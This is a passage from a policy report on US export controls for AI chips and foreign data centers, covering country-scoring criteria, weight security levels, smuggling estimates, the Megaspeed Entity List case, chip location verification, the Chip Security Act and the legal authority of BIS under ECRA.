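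The comparison with countries that BIS left off is more damaging. Smugglers have moved AI chips through India to Russia, yet India is not among the five. BIS had put Singapore on A:6, its second list of partners, years earlier. Bureaucracy Times argues that being a trading or electronics hub does not show that a country tolerates diversion. The obvious example is the UAE, whose role as a hub BIS praised in July. BIS may have good intelligence behind each decision, but unless it publishes its reasons, Brazil cannot tell what it would have to fix.

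### Can the host supervise AI systems?

The main US chip rules have never included a score for a host country's capacity to supervise AI. This omission might be reasonable if the only danger were chips ending up in China, but it is less so if the danger includes an AI system that malfunctions or helps a criminal inside a US-approved data center.

Supervision requires an authority that can obtain an operator's records and order the operator to stop a system. It also requires people who can test a model and recognize a dangerous result, and a rule that makes companies report incidents. Few countries have all of these. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute has a strong staff for testing models but has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation.

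Singapore has an AI safety institute and in November 2024 helped found an international network of such bodies, along with the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and others, but not the UAE. Singapore would probably score higher on this criterion, yet BIS promoted the UAE in July 2026 and put Singapore under license that November. BIS did not appear to consider membership of the network, though membership is weak evidence because it shows that an institute exists, not that it could stop anything.

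A supervisor has to be independent of the company it supervises. The UAE's national security advisor chairs G42, so a regulator that ordered G42 to shut down a model would be challenging one of the most powerful people in the country.

A government can be skilled at supervising AI and still have bad intentions. China makes developers register public generative AI services with its internet regulator, and it could order a company to switch one off very quickly. It might score well on supervisory skill and badly on nearly everything else the US government cares about.

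Relying on an American operator to supervise in place of the host works poorly once a foreign organization runs its own copy of the model. A government can create an agency that looks impressive on paper, so a drill would reveal more than the agency's formal design. The assessor would run a harmless test program that imitates misuse, then measure how long the operator and the regulator take to find and stop it.

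### How Washington and others have scored countries before

**The Millennium Challenge Corporation** is an American aid agency, founded in 2004, that gives large grants to poor countries with good policies. From fiscal year 2012, its scorecard had 20 indicators covering freedom and corruption, health and education, and economic policy. The data came from outside bodies such as Freedom House and the World Bank. On most indicators, a country passed by scoring above the median for countries at a similar income level. It had to pass at least ten, including control of corruption and either political rights or civil liberties.

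Governments could see exactly where they fell short, and some tried to improve. Côte d'Ivoire worked on its scores for years and won a grant of about $525 million in 2017. But a country can also fail because its peers improved and raised the median. The agency's board can also depart from the scores. In its first round, in 2004, it chose Georgia, which had failed on corruption, because it believed in the new government's reforms.

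Outside data can be manipulated too. The scorecard used the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings until the bank found that its staff had altered data for China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Azerbaijan. The bank abolished the rankings in 2021. Three of those countries are involved in US chip negotiations.

**The Financial Action Task Force** checks how well countries fight money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries visit each one and grade its government against 40 recommendations. Since 2013 they have also judged 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers, because many governments had passed laws they did not enforce. This approach is probably the best model for judging export-control enforcement. An assessor would ask Malaysia whether smuggling was illegal and how many shipments it had stopped.

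The task force puts weak performers on a "gray list", which makes banks wary of them. The UAE went on it in March 2022 and came off in February 2024 after increasing its investigations and penalties. However, members make these decisions by consensus, and their disputes with other countries can influence them. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. The task force has also acknowledged that some governments used its standards as a pretext for restricting charities.

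**Nuclear cooperation agreements** rely mostly on promises from the partner country rather than on assessing its government. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets nine nonproliferation criteria for these agreements. The partner must accept international inspections of all its nuclear activities, protect the material, and get US permission before transferring or reprocessing it. The United States can demand the material back if the partner tests a nuclear device. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE went further and gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing. American officials called this the gold standard, though Saudi Arabia spent years resisting the same pledge.

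Washington can override the criteria for a country it wants as a partner, as it did for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and kept some of its reactors closed to inspectors. The override was public: Congress passed a special law in 2006 and approved the agreement in 2008. When a president exempts a partner from one of the criteria, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it, whereas other agreements take effect unless Congress blocks them. BIS promoted the UAE without a comparable public process.

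**Excepted foreign states** are countries whose investors get lighter treatment from the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. The Treasury Department chose Australia, Canada and Britain in 2020, citing their intelligence-sharing and defense-industry ties with the United States. It then gave them time to show that they could screen risky investments themselves. New Zealand joined in 2022. Each government therefore had a reason to improve its own screening before the status became permanent.

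An investor might exploit the status by setting up a company in one of these countries, so the rules also require a check of the company's directors and main shareholders. The list's weakness is that a country without the right ties cannot earn a place by screening investments well. All four countries on it belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, while Japan, a treaty ally with its own investment screening, was not on it in 2022.

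### Choosing criteria for AI exports

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, proposed criteria for assessing host countries in its comments to the Commerce Department on the American AI Exports Program. The criteria would favor close allies and partners whose foreign policy and economic security rules match those of the United States. The department would review how closely a country's export controls match American ones and whether the country can monitor hostile countries' investments in its AI industry. It would also review rules for research funding, screening of foreign students, campus security and national cybersecurity strategy.

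Some of these are good measures of whether AI research might leak, but an assessor can learn little from campus security about chips in a commercial data center. To address the risks there, the foundation proposes duties on companies, including high cyber and physical security standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set. American firms in the program would have to disclose their foreign owners, and Commerce might bar firms in which an owner under a foreign adversary's control holds 10 percent or more, or 5 percent in sectors such as health care and defense.

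The foundation gives priority to "frontline democracies" and names Israel as the ideal partner. It also recommends Ukraine for its battle-tested AI, along with Japan and South Korea. Usefulness to the American military is a reasonable ground for sharing military technology, but it can be a misleading guide to where to put chips, because even a loyal partner may be a dangerous place for a data center if it is at war. The proposal contains no separate test of human rights or of the capacity to supervise AI.

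Other proposals discussed earlier use different criteria. The Institute for Progress would look for known smuggling routes and a record of human rights abuses, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues would build a coalition of democracies. These criteria would produce quite different lists of countries.

A country's score may also depend on who assigns it. The Commerce Department promotes American exports as well as controlling them, and the White House negotiates investments with some of the countries concerned, so either could be tempted to raise a score. Outside indices are more independent, but none of the well-known ones measures whether a country can find missing AI chips. A workable arrangement might use outside data for courts and rights, inspectors for data centers, and intelligence agencies for diversion. The U.S. government would publish its reasons for each decision without revealing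 secret sources.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose an assessor scores two countries from 0 to 10 on four criteria. The scores are invented.

| Country | Export-control enforcement | Human rights | Ties with the US | Site security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

With equal weights, A comes out ahead:

A: (8 + 2 + 9 + 7) / 4 = 6.5

B: (4 + 9 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 6.0

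If human rights count double, B does:

A: (8 + 2 × 2 + 9 + 7) / 5 = 5.6

B: (4 + 2 × 9 + 5 + 6) / 5 = 6.6

The two countries tie when the weight on rights is about 1.3 times the others, so it does not have to double to change the order. No official could defend that difference in weight as a technical finding. Measurement error also matters. If a closer look at A's customs service cut its enforcement score from 8 to 6, the countries would tie even with equal weights.

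Leaving a criterion out gives it a weight of zero. Without the score for ties to the United States, B leads by 6.3 to 5.7, so A's original advantage came from those ties. If that score is restored and a score for supervising AI is added, with 3 for A and 6 for B, B again leads, by 6.0 to 5.8.

Minimum scores would avoid some of this, as the corruption hurdle did for aid. If a country needed at least 4 on everything, B would qualify and A would not. If it needed 5, neither would. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but a government can see which low score kept it out, and a rich partner cannot make up for a bad record with a large investment.

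The averages also don't show what could go wrong in each country, which is what an official most needs to know. A's weakness is repression, so the useful conditions there are limits on police and intelligence use, with an operator that can cut off customers who break them. In B the chips are more likely to go missing, so Washington would do better to check their location regularly and ship each batch only after accounting for the previous one.

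## Whether security conditions prevent theft, diversion and remote misuse

Security conditions on foreign data centers have to address three different harms. A thief can copy a model's weights, a smuggler can move chips to a place BIS did not approve, and a barred company can rent chips remotely. Guards and fences help against the first two but not the third, because the barred company gets access as a paying customer. Counting chips or checking their location protects them only if someone notices discrepancies.

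### Theft of model weights

The best-known yardstick for the security of model weights comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack | What the defense demands |
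|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic measures such as prompt software updates and strong logins |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good corporate practice, including managed devices and limited access |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million | Weights on a few monitored systems, few people with access, a program against insider threats, outside testers |
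| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption of weights even during use, tight limits on outgoing data, strict vetting and physical security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks and purpose-built hardware |

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to get there.

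A commercial data center abroad can probably reach level 3 if a large cloud provider runs it. The security list in the AI Diffusion Rule looks roughly like level 3 with a few level 4 measures, such as the limit on outgoing data. Level 4 is doubtful even in the United States. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state programs that specifically targeted the company. Its defenses may have improved since. A data center in Thailand running Anthropic's model weights would have to match those defenses while relying on local staff and suppliers.

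Weights can also leak without hacking. In January 2024 an employee at an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, posted a version of an unreleased Mistral model online. Giving copies to fewer organizations might have prevented this leak, which a better firewall at Mistral would not have stopped.

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) questioned whether voluntary security commitments were adequate when AI developers compete hard and take inconsistent approaches. They studied seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that a regime left more gaps when any of four parts was weak: the overseer's authority and staff, the security requirements, the checks on compliance, or the penalties. The Gulf deals are strong on penalties, because Washington can hold back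 chips, but their requirements and checks are largely secret.

Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches and gave only government-enforced standards a high rating for security. Under these standards, officials would inspect sites in person and government testers would try to break in. The rating is a judgment drawn from other industries, since nobody has measured how many thefts such a regime prevents. It also concerns developers under American law, whereas BIS would need the Saudi government's agreement to send testers into a data center in Riyadh.

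### When the host government is the thief

RAND's security levels mostly describe attackers who have to get in from outside. A hostile host government can call on its own police, telephone network and local staff. RAND gives its level 4 attacker some of these advantages, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. But a host government could use all of them against a building in its own capital, which a foreign intelligence service would struggle to do against one in Virginia. A design that reaches level 4 in one country may therefore offer much less protection in another.

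The main technical defense is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted whenever it is outside the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's versions with less than $1,000 of equipment, and could undermine Nvidia's as a result. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from what their products protect against. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting space in a reputable data center, but it excludes the attack a host government could most easily carry out.

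Better hardware might eventually change this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing AI chips in enclosures that wipe their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. A developer could then send a model abroad that would run only on approved chips and that the host could use but not copy. They are confident that some version is technically feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. So far they offer a research program but no working device.

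Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no device can resist every attack. This standard is sensible for chips, since Washington can stop the next shipment when it finds tampering, but poor for weights, because the host will already have a copy by then. With today's hardware, no level of security conditions reliably stops a determined host government, and the dependable safeguard is to keep the most sensitive weights out of the country.

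### How many chips go astray

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used reported cases and other indirect evidence to estimate for CNAS that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the median is best read as an order of magnitude.

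The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including a share of the server, that is:

$1,000,000,000 / $50,000 = 20,000 chips

That pace would come to about 80,000 a year, which is within the CNAS range. The newspaper could count only the sales it found, so its figure is a minimum.

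The numbers from court cases are firmer and much lower. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors have to prove each shipment, so their totals are a poor measure of the trade they missed.

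The largest known diversion went through a chip manufacturer rather than a data center, so no condition on a foreign data center could have stopped it. CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that Huawei had used shell companies to order and obtain more than 2 million processor dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and Huawei's more advanced AI chip uses two. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained in 2026 that manufacturers such as TSMC no longer had to apply heightened scrutiny to customers that might be Chinese shell companies.

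### Chips for Chinese companies outside China

Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies may also have bought advanced chips without licenses for about a year after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Those chips may never have entered China. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed source in the chip supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. The source gave no method or range, so the figure is much weaker evidence than the CNAS estimate, even though the two numbers look similar.

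BIS said the license requirement had applied all along. An Nvidia official told Reuters the May 2026 guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. If Nvidia followed that letter for the whole year, it is hard to see how so many of its chips reached these buyers without licenses. The chips may have come through other sellers, the letter may have arrived late, or the source may be wrong.

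Not all of these chips are diverted in the ordinary sense. When a Chinese company's subsidiary installs chips in Malaysia and its engineers in Beijing use them over a network, a working location check confirms that the chips are at their declared site but cannot detect the remote use.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. According to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026), American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. The New York Times reported that the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to hand over the case and now leads a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

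On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organizations that need a license for American goods (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Fox Business). BIS listed seven companies in total, across Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, and notes that BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion occurred. Nobody has yet publicly established how many chips Megaspeed diverted, if any.

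The case is more informative about the speed of detection. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List about two years after the investigation began, and until then the list did not restrict sales to the company. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, and it still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner at the time of the listing. Either Nvidia's checks missed something or the government acted on a mistaken suspicion. House Democrats have asked for records about how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

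McGuire said the listing of Megaspeed had "ZERO effect" because BIS had left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). That may be too strong, since the rule requires a license for every item under the EAR and presumes that applications will be denied. But the listing restricts future sales and does not recover any chips Megaspeed already has.

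### Who owns the chips and where they are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI to show how much outsiders can find out about who owns AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78 percent) to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

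Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch identified facilities that hold only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with intelligence agencies and legal powers would find more. Still, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and the 140,000 smuggled chips in CNAS's median estimate could be among them without being noticed.

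Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 140,000 chips would fill 14 sites of that size. If they were spread over 100 buildings, each building would hold 1,400 chips and draw about 1.4 megawatts, and satellite images would probably show nothing unusual.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to track new chips from the factory than to find old ones later. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so a government could record every chip before it leaves the supply chain. This favors conditions that begin at the sale. Every year of exports without records adds chips that someone would later have to look for.

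### What customer checks can establish

A careful data center operator can find out whether a customer is a registered company, who its directors and recorded shareholders are, where its money comes from and whether it is on an American blacklist. These checks are enough to turn away a blacklisted buyer that uses its own name. They also leave a record for investigators and make it harder for the operator to claim ignorance.

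Ownership is harder to establish when someone hides it. A company in Singapore might have a Singaporean director, a local bank account and a plausible product, yet do all its work for a firm in Shenzhen under a private agreement that the company registry would not show. The customer might also resell its computing time to someone the operator has never heard of. The January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register requires a list of remote users for chips going to China, but applicants can list only the users they know about when they apply.

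A customer's purpose is even harder to determine, because the operator usually has only the customer's own description and some technical records. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Researchers have used similar signals to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such methods against customers who disguise their work. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the customer was training a model, not why, since a hospital and a weapons laboratory might produce very similar records.

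Customers can also spread their work among providers. Egan and Heim have proposed that each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a set threshold. Take the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used for model weights. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour:

10^26 / (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

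If a customer splits this among ten providers, each sees 7 million, and a warning set at half the threshold never goes off. Training a single model across ten companies' data centers would be slow and awkward, but running a finished model for many users is much easier to split, and a barred company may need computing power for that as much as for training. Providers would have to share customer records to detect the splitting, and competitors in different countries have little reason to do that.

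The Institute for Progress recommends confidential computing for wary host governments, but this technology also prevents the operator from seeing what a barred user is doing. A host country that wants complete privacy from the US government is therefore asking it to rely on the initial customer check.

The government has required few of these checks for long. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The November 2026 license requirement for large-scale rental gives exporters a new reason to ask who will use a data center, but its effects will take time to appear. Because an operator can end a rental at any time, checking customers throughout the contract, even weakly, may be more useful than a single thorough check.

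### Inspections and usage reports

Inspecting a known data center is easier than it sounds. Suppose an operator has declared 40,000 chips and 2 percent of them, or 800, are missing. An inspector who picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has the following chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

A small team could detect a fairly modest loss in a day or two if it chooses the sample and confirms each chip's identity electronically. The same sample would fail to detect a loss of only 40 chips about 86 percent of the time, though that loss would matter much less.

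An inspection shows where the chips are on the day it takes place, but to learn who used them before then, inspectors depend on usage reports that the operator writes itself. Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches to measuring training all relied on figures that developers reported, without an independent technical check.

Electricity use provides a rough check on how many chips an operator says it is running. A data center uses about 1 kilowatt per H100, so one with 40,000 busy chips should draw around 40 megawatts. If the meter shows 20, many of the chips are idle or elsewhere. However, meter readings can't be used to distinguish AI from climate modeling, and small projects add little to the total. Training BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

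Staffing is the bigger constraint. In fiscal year 2023, BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks, a record at the time. These are visits to confirm that a foreign buyer is using an item as promised, and they covered everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. BIS had between 500 and 600 employees, with about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. According to the 2025 CNAS report, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. That region includes four of the five countries BIS singled out in November 2026.

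There is no public count of foreign sites with controlled AI chips to compare with those 1,500 visits. As a rough illustration, the 3.36 million chips that Epoch could not assign to China or a major owner would fill about 2,000 sites if each held 1,700 chips, the size of the small order that the AI Diffusion Rule exempted. Visiting each site twice a year would take 4,000 inspections, more than two and a half times the number BIS carried out for all products in 2023. Some of those chips are in the United States, and many sites are larger, so the real number of sites could be much lower. Even so, BIS could not have visited them all without neglecting the rest of its work.

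Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million. By comparison, Nvidia made $2.4 billion in a single recent quarter from selling less advanced chips to China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). BIS can get more from its budget by concentrating on large orders and known smuggling routes, and by paying for tips from employees, who can see servers leave a warehouse when a yearly inspection would miss it. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*).

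Inspectors also need the host government's permission. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a foreign company on a list of unverified buyers if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60. Punishing a company for its government's refusal seems unfair, but it gives the company a reason to lobby its own officials. A promise to admit inspectors is therefore one of the more useful assurances Washington can ask of a host country and one of the easiest to test.

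Enforcement will probably become more expensive. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, so more people find it worth acquiring. In his framework, export controls and cloud rules delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. He recommends investing in forms of enforcement whose costs rise slowly as the number of people to watch increases. Automated location checks should meet that standard better than inspections, which require another visit for every new site.

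### Location verification and other hardware

Location checks time a chip's response to a signal from a server, a method the AI Diffusion Rule suggested. A fast response proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one is ambiguous because the network may be busy. A chip that is switched off doesn't respond at all. The operator then has to explain the missing response, which still helps inspectors decide where to go first.

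The timing method rests on well-established physics, and Nvidia has built software that can help locate its chips. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits. This is the largest practical step so far, but it is only Nvidia's promise about its own customers, and the company has an interest in showing Congress that it can police itself.

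These checks have not yet been shown to work against someone trying to defeat them. Their security depends on a secret key inside the chip, and experience with confidential computing shows how hard it is to protect keys from someone who holds the hardware. A convincing trial would give an independent team a few hundred chips, let it try to move them unnoticed and publish the results. The trial should test the checks against the methods of both a smuggling ring and a state laboratory, since the laboratory might succeed where the ring failed.

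Checks on what a chip is doing are further off. Ansari rates on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations and report the total, as needing research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters of this kind, but engineers built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. One proposed design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, which is less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

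Chips therefore have room for metering, but the designs lack working prototypes, so negotiators cannot yet rely on them as a safeguard. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. That would put such chips in wide use between late 2031 and 2034, counting from April 2026, when he wrote. Millions of older chips would still be running without metering.

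### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking a condition of export. As of December 5, 2026, it is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reports that in July 2026 the bill was heading for the Senate's annual defense bill. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the final defense package, the last approval its backers needed. Congress still has to vote on the package, but the act has a good chance because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

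How much the Chip Security Act would achieve depends on details that have changed between drafts. The July *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have accepted timed signals or periodic audits at the approved site as proof. An American company in continuous control of the chips could instead certify that it had accounted for all of them. An August text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) was stricter. Within a year of enactment, every covered chip would need a mechanism that permits location verification before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

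Faisal describes the December 2026 version as directing the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the act's effect would depend on what BIS accepts. If a spreadsheet and an annual visit count as inventory monitoring, the act would largely write existing good practice into law. If BIS instead requires timed signals, it would get continuous information about new chips in countries where it has one officer or none.

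The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further methods, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. The reporting requirement might prove more valuable than the study, because Nvidia hears from distributors and repair shops long before BIS does.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that campaigns for the act, argues that with location verification, BIS would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling, so American companies could export more. This argument is persuasive for countries such as Malaysia, where the main worry has been that chips will be moved elsewhere. But location verification would do little to justify looser terms where the worry is who rents the chips, or what a host government might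 do with model weights stored alongside them.

### Conditions and the evidence for them

The ratings in the last column are judgments about how well each condition works against someone who is trying to evade it.

| Condition | Harm it addresses | Means of checking | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity standard | Theft of weights by criminals | Outside assessors, simulated attacks | Moderate: long use in other industries, little public data on weights |
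| Staff vetting and limited access | Theft by insiders | Personnel records, access logs | Moderate, but weak if the host government can compel staff |
| Confidential computing | Theft by the operator or host | Electronic proof from the chip | Weak against physical access |
| No sensitive weights in the country | Theft by the host | The developer's own records | Strong for that site |
| On-site chip counts | Diversion from declared sites | Random samples of serial numbers | Strong for declared sites, none for hidden ones |
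| Location verification | Diversion | Timed signals to trusted servers | Moderate: sound physics, no convincing public trial against skilled evasion |
| Customer checks | Rental by barred users | Company registries, payment records, audits | Weak on hidden owners and true purpose |
| Usage reports | Rental by barred users, undeclared training | Comparison with billing and electricity records | Moderate with an honest operator, otherwise weak |
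| On-chip metering | Undeclared training | Signed reports from the chip | None yet: designs without working prototypes |

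## The legal basis for conditions on chips and data centers abroad

American law reaches a data center in Johor, Malaysia, even though its owner may have no office in the United States and its chips were probably made in Taiwan. This is because BIS regulates the chips and keeps that power each time they change hands. It has much less power over the building, the staff or the computing service the operator sells. Most of the legal disputes are about how far BIS can use its power over the chips to make up for its limited power over the rest.

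### What Congress authorized

ECRA's main grant of authority, at 50 U.S.C. 4812, directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether by Americans or foreigners. BIS exercises this power for the Commerce Department. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so it can happen even if the chip isn't moved.

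The next section of the statute, 4813, lets the government require licenses and attach conditions that bind both Americans and foreigners. This is the clearest legal basis for demanding guards, customer checks or inspections. Congress did not list which conditions are allowed, and BIS has imposed a wide range of them. The January 2026 rule on chips for China, for example, requires the exporter to certify that chip factories will not divert capacity from American orders to fill Chinese ones.

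Congress set some limits on these controls. Under section 4811 of ECRA, they should serve national security or foreign policy, take account of the American economy and go only as far as necessary. ECRA also bars BIS from charging a fee to consider a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. These two prohibitions probably explain why the US government collects its 25 percent of H200 sales to China as a tariff on chips entering the United States.

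Section 4812 also covers what Americans do abroad, but only for a short list of activities, such as work on nuclear weapons or for foreign military and intelligence services. BIS can therefore forbid an American engineer from helping a foreign intelligence service even when no controlled chip is involved. It has no similar power over a foreigner who only provides a service.

### Controls on end users and end uses

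Much of the EAR depends on what the item is and where it is going. Part 744 adds license requirements based on who will receive the item or what they will do with it. Some of its sections cover weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and supercomputers in China. Most apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which gives every seller along the chain a reason to question the next buyer.

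The Entity List is also in Part 744. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a foreign organization by majority vote and remove one by unanimous vote. To add one, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the organization is acting against American security or foreign policy interests or might do so. It does not have to prove a violation, so BIS could list Megaspeed for a "significant risk" of diversion.

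In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. It then suspended the change until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, a data center operator now has to check both the names of its customers and suppliers and the names of their owners against the list.

### Chips made abroad with American technology

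The foreign direct product rule gives BIS power over chips that never enter the United States. It makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if the item is produced directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was. An AI chip must also be on the control list, as the H100 is. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines to deposit and etch layers of material on silicon, and most chip designers use American software. An H100 shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to the EAR.

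BIS can also limit the rule to certain destinations. The October 2022 version was aimed at China, while the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule covered the whole world. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it removed most of the rest of that rule. A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. But because the scope is already worldwide, BIS can require licenses for another country without first extending its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

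ECRA does not define when a foreign-made chip is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". BIS had used foreign direct product rules for decades when Congress passed the act in 2018, and Congress kept the existing regulations in force, which is a good argument that it accepted them. Critics reply that an American machine in a Taiwanese factory is a weak connection to the United States. The hard drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million in 2023 over foreign-made drives it had sold to Huawei, so no court examined the rule in that case.

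### What binds a foreign operator in practice

The exporter usually holds the license. The EAR require the exporter to tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the license requires it, to get their written acknowledgment. A foreign operator that breaks a condition it has accepted violates American law. Civil penalties can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. American authorities may struggle to enforce these penalties abroad, for example to collect a fine in Jakarta or extradite a manager from Abu Dhabi.

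Exporters therefore write the same duties into their sales contracts, which an operator's local courts or an arbitrator may be more willing to enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is not a party to these contracts and would normally depend on the seller to sue. Validated end user status partly avoids this problem because BIS approves the foreign operator directly, under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, and can withdraw the approval if the operator breaks the terms.

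The threat of losing supplies is usually what makes a foreign company comply. In April 2018 BIS cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, for lying about how it had disciplined staff after earlier violations. ZTE said within weeks that its main operations had stopped. To get its supplies back, it agreed in June to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept for ten years compliance officers chosen by the United States.

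ZTE constantly needed new American parts, whereas a data center with its chips already installed can operate for longer without new American supplies. An operator with no plans to expand would lose the least if those supplies were cut off.

### Eighteen months of uncertainty

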